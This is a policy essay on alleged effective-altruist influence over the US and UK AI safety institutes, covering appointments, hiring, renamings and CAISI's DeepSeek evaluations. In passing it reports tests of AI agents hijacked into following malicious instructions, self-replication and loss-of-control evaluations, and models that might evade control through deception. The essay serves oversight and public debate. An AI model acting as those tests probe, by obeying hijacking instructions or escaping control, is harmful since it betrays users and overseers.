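Christiano's beliefs and qualifications are also hard to separate. He started a group to look for dangerous abilities because he was worried about them, years before most computer scientists gave the subject much thought. In 2024, most candidates with that experience would have shared his worry, whatever Raimondo thought of effective altruism. This makes the appointment easier to defend, but an institute that hires only on experience will end up with a narrow range of opinion. Putting skeptical measurement scientists on the same team would have been a sensible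 response, and it is close to what Kaushik was asking for.

### The institute's work in 2024

Biden's order required NIST to develop ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. The institute tested Claude in both areas in the fall of 2024 and OpenAI's o1 model that December.

The order also called for guidelines on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. In July the institute published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The order also covered AI-generated content, and in November NIST published a report on labeling and detecting it.

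The July draft is hard to reconcile with the idea that Christiano was steering the institute toward his own concerns. He is known for worrying that AI systems will escape human control, but the draft was about people who deliberately use a model to do harm. He could have justified addressing loss of control, because Biden's definition of a dual-use model included systems that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

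A better place to look for Christiano's influence is one part of the Claude test, in which US AISI measured how well the model could improve other machine-learning models. The order did not single out this ability. In his 2026 statement, Christiano gave automated AI research as his first reason for expecting a dangerous acceleration, so the test fits his view of the risks. But any government would want to know how soon AI can do the work of AI engineers. This was only one of the four areas tested, so it was not much of a departure from the mandate, but a tester's beliefs could affect this sort of choice.

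VentureBeat also reported that other critics of effective altruism feared a focus on future catastrophe would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The Claude tests did not cover either. NIST addressed both in separate guidance on generative AI that July, and Biden had given most of the work on discrimination to other agencies, so the omission looks more like a division of labor than neglect. In any case, critics concerned about innovation would have little reason to want more federal testing for bias.

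The institute's work in 2024 therefore matched its instructions well. This does not answer the objection that people with the same beliefs had helped write those instructions. RAND staff did help, though how much is disputed. Kelly and Latonero also worked on the order, but as White House officials with no known ties to effective altruism.

### Under the Trump administration

The Trump administration had not written those instructions and had little sympathy for people it called doomers. Yet in July 2026, eighteen months into Trump's term, Transformer still listed Christiano as CAISI's head of AI safety and counted him among the strongest technical staff in Washington. Two people familiar with the center said that its testing and research had continued as they had under Biden. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy, so a critic may reasonably discount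 the praise. His continued employment is easier to confirm because the OpenAI Foundation also described his government service as "spanning two administrations".

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, so it was not neglecting the center. Officials who were willing to do that and still kept Christiano presumably did not see him as an obstacle, or valued his skills more than they disliked his opinions. He may also have lasted partly because nobody had to reappoint him.

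A suspicious reader could see the continuity as entrenchment, with the same people carrying on regardless of who won the election. That reading would be much more persuasive if the center had ignored new orders than if its new bosses wanted the same tests.

By September his role had changed. The OpenAI Foundation called him a senior technical adviser at CAISI. Financial News (2026) wrote that he had left CAISI but was still advising a safety office in the Commerce Department, presumably CAISI itself. He had probably stopped running the tests and stayed on as an adviser.

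That month he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of the for-profit company. He agreed to recuse himself in his government role from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal was suitably broad, but it meant that he could advise the government on AI testing but not take part in it.

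Financial News reported suspicions that AI companies were recruiting officials to influence regulation. Some safety researchers were also unhappy, and one resigned from a research community that Christiano belonged to, arguing that AI companies had captured the field of AI safety. This complaint about regulatory capture is nearly the reverse of the one VentureBeat had attributed to NIST's scientists.

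In the November interview, Christiano said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft, which he thought would take at least months and possibly a year. Critics who say the institutes harm innovation can fairly cite this as evidence that the man who had run the government's tests wanted to slow AI development. He argued partly from a fear that many of them would recognize, that China would steal American methods and race ahead. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and acknowledged that few people shared his view.

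## Britain's institute and its links to effective altruism

Paul Christiano joined the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, before he joined the American government. The taskforce became UK AISI two months later, and British journalists soon asked whether effective altruists had too much influence over it. The question matters more in Britain than in America because the British institute is much larger and has filled many senior technical jobs without open competition.

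### The press accounts of 2023

That autumn, Politico Europe and several other outlets wrote about effective altruists' influence on Rishi Sunak's AI policy. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), by The Citizens, a campaign group that investigates technology companies, examined the backgrounds of the taskforce's members. It found that some were effective altruists and warned that private interests might unduly influence the taskforce.

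The Byline Times investigation (2023) also covered Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur then on trial for fraud, who had given tens of millions of dollars to effective altruist causes. Leaders of the movement had reportedly dismissed warnings about him years earlier. That reflects badly on their judgment of donors, but it is little evidence of how the taskforce would test a model.

The bluntest version appeared in December 2023 in spiked, an online magazine that opposes most regulation. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and argued that a few obscure subcultures owed their influence to money from Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz.

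Critics could fairly point out how quickly catastrophic risk had become a government priority, but Sunak's advisers didn't rely only on worries about extinction. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, helped design the taskforce, according to Time. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported that, in a television interview that June, he distinguished existential risk from near-term dangers and called the near-term ones "actually pretty scary". He said people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. People can worry about both threats without being longtermists, though RAND's experiment suggests he overstated what a chatbot of that time could add to a biological attack.

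### Hogarth, Clifford and their investments

The critics have a better case about Ian Hogarth, the entrepreneur and investor whom the government chose to chair the taskforce in June 2023. Two months earlier, he had published a Financial Times essay headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". In it he floated the idea of confining work on such systems to a highly secure facility and banning it everywhere else, which goes well beyond licensing. Critics who feared that the institute would slow the industry therefore had some basis for this in its first chair's own writing.

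However, the institute that Hogarth later chaired said it had no say over releases, and there is no sign that he tried to turn it into the regime he had described. He had also invested his own money in AI development, which counts against the idea that he was an enemy of it.

When the government appointed Hogarth, it said he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them (UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). According to the science ministry's register (DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*), four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, the image-generation company Stability AI, the safety startup Conjecture and Lakera, which makes security tools for AI systems. He sold his shares in all but Stability AI, and arranged to make no personal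 gain from those. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had not considered it in scope.

Hogarth sold at June 2023 prices, whenever the sales took place. Anthropic has since become many times more valuable, so he probably gave up a great deal of money. This arrangement was stricter than just telling him to sell, because he could not profit from anything the taskforce did while he was looking for a buyer.

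Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope, to keep the institute's confidential information from outside interests, and to recuse himself from procurement involving companies he had a stake in. These promises are harder for outsiders to check than a share sale. But a financial interest in AI companies would have given him a reason to go easy on them, and critics concerned about innovation were not worried about that.

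Clifford's later career is a reason not to rely too heavily on such arrangements. He had been vice-chair of the institute's advisory board, and he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate public body that funds ambitious research. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic and at first kept the ARIA post. He resigned from ARIA that September, after Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, objected (Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026)).

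ARIA was an Anthropic customer. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, a government department had assessed the conflict of interest and approved controls for it, but the arrangement lasted only five days once Parliament became involved. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial talks with the company. The episode shows that officials can approve controls that Parliament then finds inadequate, but it does not show that anyone softened a test at UK AISI.

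### Who the institute hired, and how

The taskforce's early recruits included people from organizations close to effective altruism. Computer Weekly reported that eleven weeks after the taskforce started work, its researchers included people who had worked at Microsoft and DeepMind, and others from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The last three study how to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and all have received money from Open Philanthropy. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside an Oxford institute run by the longtermist philosopher Nick Bostrom.

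These connections are much more extensive than those among US AISI's leaders, of whom only Christiano had a publicly known link. Some of the other early British appointees had quite different backgrounds. *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* lists a practicing family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges as an advisory board member, and Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine-learning researcher, as research director.

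The way Britain's institute hired makes it especially hard to judge whether it chose people for their beliefs over better candidates. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, but the law lets the commission make exceptions when the service needs them. In 2024 the institute told the commission that it was competing for people who expected to start work about a week after applying.

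The commission agreed to try "class approvals", which let the institute fill certain types of job without asking permission for each person. The institute had to follow set conditions, including technical and behavioral interviews, and report on the appointments. The commission was satisfied enough to expand the scheme and offer it to other organizations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom the institute hired under these exceptions at senior pay between April and October 2025, each for 24 months. Seven were engineers, one was the head of alignment, and two worked on AI's effects on society. The list gives their job titles but not their previous employers, and it doesn't show who else could have done the work.

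This is the critics' best evidence about selection, although they have made little use of it. The six members of the House Science Committee complained in 2023 that NIST was planning awards without a competition, and UK AISI had permission to make appointments without one. A small team that recruits quickly will tend to hire people it already knows, and the interviews test competence but do not stop the team from hiring within a narrow circle.

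The government says that the skills didn't exist elsewhere in the civil service and that slower hiring would have lost the best candidates. That is plausible, given what AI companies pay, but the answer would be more reassuring if the institute published a summary of where its staff came from. The institute did hold an open competition for the post of director in June 2026.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

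On February 14, 2025, seven months after Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute. He told the Munich Security Conference, "In the UK, we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists." He also said the institute's scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

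Bias had been one of the institute's founding subjects, so this narrowed its scope. Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah ten days later that other programs in his department would address bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination.

Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers published the weights. He also said the institute would work with the Defence Ministry's laboratory on models' scientific abilities.

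Little else changed at the institute. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced no cut in staff or funding. Hogarth stayed on as chair and said the institute had focused on security from the start. That was partly true. WiredGov carried advertisements from January 2024, a year before the new name, for jobs leading the institute's tests of cyber misuse and loss of control.

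The AI Security Institute kept growing. *Director AISI*, its advertisement for the director's job, puts the staff at about 200, so The New York Times' count of roughly 100 probably covered only the technical staff.

Someone who thought the old institute promoted doomers' views could see the new name as a cosmetic change. Kyle rejected the doomsayers, but in the same speech he said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that governments must avoid it "at all costs". He kept the subject that most interests effective altruists, and the one he dropped mostly interests their rivals.

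The announcement also raised a question about independence from industry. On the same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services, which made the government both a partner of the company and a tester of its models. Kyle assured developers that testing was "not a barrier to market access". That assurance is welcome to people worried about delay, but less welcome to those who want tough testing.

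### How much of the work concerns loss of control?

The AI Security Institute doesn't appear to publish its spending by subject, so outsiders have to estimate it from less direct evidence, such as its list of six priority risks. Three are about people misusing AI: for cyberattacks, for dangerous science (mainly chemical and biological) and for other crimes. The fourth is autonomous systems that escape control or do harm without human oversight. The other two are AI's influence on people's beliefs and behavior, and its wider effects on society.

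The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a similar balance. One of its main chapters covers loss of control, and others cover agents, abilities in key fields, safeguards, effects on society and open-source models. The tests behind the loss-of-control chapter include simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers. They measure whether a model could do these things, not whether it would try to.

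The AI Security Institute's research on solutions leans further toward loss of control. A separate list of its research areas has entries for alignment, controlling systems that are "somewhat misaligned", and autonomy. Its largest known grant program, the Alignment Project, has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams. That equals about two-fifths of the institute's annual budget, but it overstates the share of the budget that goes to the project, because outside partners contributed and the grants may be spread over more than one year.

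The AI Security Institute's publications are a poor guide to its priorities because it keeps some findings secret. It withheld its biology results in the 2024 Claude test, so its publications could make biology seem less important to the institute than it is. Its website posts from May 2026 include two on cyberattacks and one on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. Its October 2026 vacancies include a job on the chemical and biological team and one on human influence.

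At a rough guess, about half the institute's effort goes to misuse, with far more of it going to cyberattacks and biology than to other crime. Loss of control probably accounts for between a quarter and a third, including the grants, and persuasion and other effects on society for the rest. These figures could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, partly because the same team handles cyberattacks and autonomous systems, and a model that can break into computers is a concern in both areas.

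### Doctrine or ministers' instructions?

The institute has mostly done what ministers asked, which would be unlikely if this mix reflected a doctrine they didn't share. Loss of control was among the institute's four original priorities under Sunak, and Kyle kept it. He asked for work on criminal misuse, and the institute set up the team and added the subject to its priorities. He told it to leave bias alone, and bias is absent from the current list. In October 2025 another Labour minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that the institute studied cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

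The change of government is a limited test of capture, because Labour never told the institute to stop working on loss of control. Nobody knows what its staff would have done if it had. They obeyed an instruction to stop working on bias, but a researcher who cared mainly about extinction would have found that easy to accept.

A more persuasive version of the critics' argument is that the institute now helps shape the views of the ministers who instruct it. In late November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. They also wrote that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times,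 *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and announced that humans must remain in control of AI. Liam Byrne, the MP who had asked the question, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and said it was "really helping us in this particular moment". So a body that effective altruists helped to staff has directly affected a prime minister's policy.

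But ministers set up the institute to give them this kind of advice, and the directors said they were "highly uncertain" about their conclusion. Burnham also had other sources. He told the committee that people at the AI companies had asked for intervention, and that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, pointed to headlines about AI agents hacking governments and thought the decision to create the institute looked shrewder "with each passing day". Worry about losing control of AI is no longer confined to a subculture, as a critic could say it was in 2023.

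Critics abroad have also objected to the institute's reach. Senator Ted Cruz complained about British influence on American AI policy, and in September 2026 the White House interrupted the institute's access to new American models for 17 days.

### Critics who wanted more work on present harms

Many of the first critics of effective altruists in Whitehall wanted more regulation of AI. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) argued that Sunak's summit was concentrating on a "far-off apocalypse" and neglecting harms AI was already causing, and blamed the combined influence of Big Tech and effective altruism. The complaint about neglect had some merit. The Record reported that ministers had lost interest in an earlier idea for an independent body with legal powers to scrutinize the public sector's use of algorithms. Meanwhile, the taskforce was taking up cyber and biological threats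 that national authorities already covered.

The 2025 renaming made these critics unhappier. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had dropped bias from the institute's remit (The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He also wanted attention to inequality, jobs and the environment (UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). The AI Now Institute objected to the closer ties with defense on the grounds that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own (*AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*).

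They and the innovation-side critics rely on the same few facts: Hogarth's investments, the recruits from safety nonprofits and the money from Moskovitz. They also share vocabulary. The magazine spiked took its label for the "weirdos", TESCREAL, from Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, two prominent critics of the AI industry. The acronym groups effective altruism and longtermism with five other movements, including transhumanism. The agreement between the two camps therefore doesn't independently confirm that anyone captured the institute.

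The critics also disagree about who benefits from talk of doom. The Citizens thought that it helped large technology companies by drawing attention away from what they were already doing. Innovation-side critics think that it leads to rules that hold the industry back. Both could be partly right if the rules hurt small companies more than large ones, but UK AISI has imposed no rules on either. The neglect of bias is easier to establish, since Kyle announced it himself. It is a reasonable complaint about ministers' priorities, but it doesn't support calls for the government to do less.

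## How the US institute was renamed and redirected in 2025

Britain's ministers renamed their institute but left most of its work unchanged. The US institute got its new name after months in which it seemed likely to lose most of its staff.

President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the instructions behind much of US AISI's work in 2024. But Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that the repeal did not abolish the institute.

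### The Paris speech and the layoff threat

Opinion about the institute was already divided. According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies wanted Congress to fund it and make it permanent. Ted Cruz, the incoming chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had vocally criticized Biden's order. JD Vance, the vice president-elect, had told a Senate hearing that over-regulation would help only established technology companies. Lobbying by such companies gave his suspicion some support, but the institute could do little to hold back smaller rivals because it had no power to regulate.

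Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris on February 11. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) approvingly reported his qualification that he did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window". *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style regulation. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that the institute's staff were not allowed to attend the summit, which was arguably a worse sign for them than the speech.

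Eight days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to be fired imminently, which would leave the institute "gutted". Federal employees are typically on probation for their first year or two, and most of the institute's staff still were because it was so new. According to Meyer, up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees were expected to be fired. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST's director had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head to defend it.

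Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Meyer that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". She thought it coordinated work that the whole industry needed. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cuts at NIST "a gift to China", and Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, argued that the cuts would probably delay Trump's own AI goals. An administration focused on innovation could accept these arguments. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy called the institute "the only office protecting us against catastrophe", an exaggeration, since other departments also work on nuclear and biological threats.

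On March 3, NIST fired 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number feared. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies and that none of the 73 were technical staff, while Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) described the 42 as people hired under special provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law behind the subsidies. Neither article reported that anyone at the institute had lost a job. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) reported that the firings still worried technology trade groups.

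The episode is poor evidence that the administration thought the institute was captured. The administration was firing probationary employees across the government, so the institute's staff were at risk because they were new. Officials who believed that effective altruists had taken over the institute could have used the firings to remove them, but apparently didn't.

### The March agreement with outside researchers

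That month, NIST sent a revised cooperative research agreement to the institute's consortium, a group of outside organizations that work with it. WIRED first reported the changes, which *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) summarized. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". According to Biometric Update, the previous agreement had strongly encouraged work on discriminatory behavior related to gender, race, age and economic inequality.

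Biometric Update also wrote that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Smith's narrower, more specific account is probably closer to the truth. NIST changed what it asked of its partners, but there is no sign that it stopped them from studying these subjects elsewhere.

Smith, who directs a responsible AI program at Berkeley, argued that fairness is partly about whether a product works. In a study she co-wrote, ChatGPT's responses showed 9% lower comprehension when people wrote in varieties of English other than standard American and British, which would presumably matter to a company selling a chatbot in India. She also thought that calling such research "ideological" was itself a political stance. The administration could reply that researchers' values influence which disparities they measure, but following its own instruction also requires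 a value judgment about what counts as an unbiased answer to a political question.

The three deleted terms come from rival groups. "AI safety" is the usual name for the field that effective altruists fund, while "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" are more common among researchers who study present harms, many of whom dislike effective altruism. NIST dropped all three, which suggests it was rejecting the Biden administration's vocabulary more than the influence of one movement.

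### Lutnick's statement

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on June 3. The renaming was consistent with his testimony at his confirmation hearing in January, when he praised NIST's AI scientists and recommended a "light-touch model" based on standards, like the one in cybersecurity.

In his announcement, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about past censorship and gave the center six tasks. The table compares these tasks with the institute's earlier mission, using its founding announcement, its work in 2024 and Kelly's March 2024 description of her aims, as recounted in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

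| | US AISI, before the change | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content | Security of AI systems, voluntary standards, and measurement of American and foreign capabilities |
| Risk areas | Mainly biology and cybersecurity in its own tests, with bias also a subject for its partners | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
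| Relation to industry | Voluntary agreements and feedback on safety | Voluntary agreements, and a role as industry's main contact in government for AI testing |
| Foreign models | Not mentioned among its three founding jobs | Compare them with American models, track their adoption, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| International role | Work with allies toward a level playing field for companies | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and seek American dominance of standards |

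FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same". That description is fair for its dealings with American developers, but less so for its foreign work. Kelly had wanted governments to cooperate so that companies could compete on equal terms, while Lutnick wanted the center to argue against other governments' rules.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" is the most relevant to the claim of ideological capture, because it seems to exclude the more speculative fears that critics associate with doomers. There is a good case for this limit. A center with about 30 people can't study everything, and skeptics can check a demonstrable risk, such as whether a model can break into a test computer. In 2023, the leaders of the House Science Committee had similarly complained about speculative claims.

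Limiting the institute to demonstrable risks is a problem because someone has to look for a risk before anyone can demonstrate it. Lutnick can't have meant the limit very strictly, since he included biosecurity even though the experiments by RAND and OpenAI had found no significant effect from chatbots.

### The Action Plan's tasks

The White House published its AI Action Plan seven weeks later, on July 23. The text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, criticizes Biden's order for foreshadowing "an onerous regulatory regime" but names CAISI in more than fifteen recommendations. Working with model developers and other agencies, the center was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

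CAISI was also to help:

- test foreign systems for backdoors and Chinese models for political bias
- gather intelligence on foreign AI projects
- write guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations
- set security standards for military and intelligence data centers
- protect American developers from hackers and disloyal insiders
- prepare the government to respond to AI failures.

The plan also called for CAISI to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability, control and robustness. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing, defines these as understanding how AI systems work, "ensuring AI systems remain in human control" and withstanding attacks. Lutnick had not mentioned control in June, but the White House added it within two months. Its reasons were military, since commanders can't safely rely on a system whose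 behavior they can't predict. But much of the research would be the same as the interpretability and control work that has long interested effective altruists.

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) was "particularly excited" about the section on frontier evaluations. He writes for the Institute for Law & AI, which studies how law should deal with advanced AI.

Other parts of the plan more obviously repudiated Biden's policies. The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general framework for managing AI risks. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown, noted that the framework didn't specifically mention misinformation.

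The plan's recommendations also had no legal force, as IFP pointed out. IFP estimated that even a "limited" center, which could not afford to join the DARPA program, would cost $26 million a year. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, so its long list of tasks better reflects what the administration wanted than what the center could do.

### What changed in practice

Staff numbers are hard to compare because neither administration seems to have published a headcount. Kelly left, but Paul Christiano stayed on as head of AI safety for at least another year. Some employees may have left because of the February threat, even if NIST didn't fire them.

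By 2026 the administration was trying to enlarge the center. Its $27 million request for fiscal 2027 included $16 million for expansion, partly to test frontier systems faster and evaluate Chinese models. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Republican congressman Jay Obernolte thought the center probably needed close to $100 million a year.

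The agreements with developers continued and grew in number. US AISI had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, said that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, and had reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The revised contracts don't appear to be public. But in a March presentation, NIST (2026) said the center's agreements with frontier developers let it access models before and after release, exchange results confidentially and attack the models' safeguards, all of which US AISI had done with Claude in 2024.

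The same presentation listed RAND and METR among CAISI's outside partners. METR is a testing group that began as a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Critics had attacked the institute in 2023 over its supposed links to RAND, yet the Trump administration was openly working with RAND. NIST described these partnerships as exchanges of benchmarks and data, and did not mention grants. A critic could still say that the old network had survived the change of government, but by then the new administration had had more than a year to end the partnerships.

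By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. US AISI published two in 2024, so most of the 40 probably came later. But NIST did not give dates for the evaluations, so the total doesn't show how much faster the center worked under its new name.

The clearest change was in what the institute published. US AISI's two reports were about American models. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which covers the period up to August 2026, mentioned three CAISI evaluations, all of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It found no public evidence of how federal agencies used the results. In June 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports of an order to stop publishing the center's findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

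### The DeepSeek evaluations

CAISI's first big report on Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The center also tested whether attackers could hijack agents, for example to send phishing emails or steal passwords in a simulated office. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. The report also found that DeepSeek's models repeated more of the Chinese government's claims than the American models did.

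Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The subject and the publicity plainly suited the administration, but the center was using existing methods on new targets. The hijacking tests built on work that US AISI had published in January 2025, the month Trump took office.

CAISI's next major DeepSeek report shows more independence. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results put it level with models about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some non-public ones that DeepSeek could not have trained its model on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly.

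CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method from educational testing. The method gives each model a capability level, θ, and each task a difficulty level, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If capability and difficulty are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI finds the levels that best fit all the scores, then converts them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

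The finding on cost was less favorable to American companies. In September 2025, CAISI had found an American model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026, it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would have had little reason to publish this if it existed only to praise American AI.

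### A correction or a new label?

The Trump administration was well placed to find out whether effective altruists had captured US AISI. It had access to the institute's staff and files, no loyalty to Biden's appointees and a political interest in exposing them. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation but did not identify any test the institute had run for ideological reasons. The work the administration dropped or played down was on bias and AI-generated content, which mattered more to critics of effective altruism than to effective altruists.

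The renamed institute kept the tests for biological and cyber misuse, which effective altruists care about a lot. It also kept the TRAINS taskforce, the group of security agencies that US AISI had set up in November 2024, and NIST continued to publish joint work with UK AISI. The renaming therefore looks much more like a new label than a correction to the core of the institute's work.

Outside that core, more than the name changed for researchers who had joined the consortium to study discrimination and for foreign officials who had expected American help in writing AI rules. People who believe that the government should not judge whether a chatbot is fair can reasonably call this a correction, but it corrected a Biden administration policy that elected officials had chosen openly. Such a change is an ordinary result of an election and can happen without anyone having captured the institute.

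A more careful critic could argue that staff and outside experts persuaded the new government to adopt their priorities. That is possible, and the Action Plan's inclusion of control research fits it. But Republicans had their own reasons to want such a center. The Republican-led House Science Committee approved a bill for a similar one in 2024, and its staff later wrote that Lutnick's changes and the plan's recommendations on evaluation were in line with that bill. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, calls on Congress to give CAISI a legal basis and more money, and to protect its mission "against political turnover".

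## The claim that the US institute served censorship

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that US AISI would become CAISI, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In the Department of Commerce statement, he did not say who had censored what or name any test, guideline or company. He added that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute had never issued a mandatory standard.

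Republicans in Congress had already made the charge in more detail. Senator Ted Cruz made it in a letter in November 2024, as did staff of the House Judiciary Committee in a report that December. Cruz's committee returned to it in a longer paper in autumn 2025. They wrote mostly about other parts of the government, and often implicated the institute only by association.

They had roughly this mechanism in mind. The government defines harmful output so broadly that it includes lawful opinions. A government body then tests models for such output, and developers who want a good result train their models to refuse some questions or slant the answers. Users may never learn that the government was involved, because the developer makes the change.

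China has a system much like this. Its 2023 rules require developers of public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and many of these chatbots must pass a security assessment before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test each model on a bank of questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. So the fear has some basis, but critics need evidence that the American institute did something similar.

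### Cruz's letter on foreign influence

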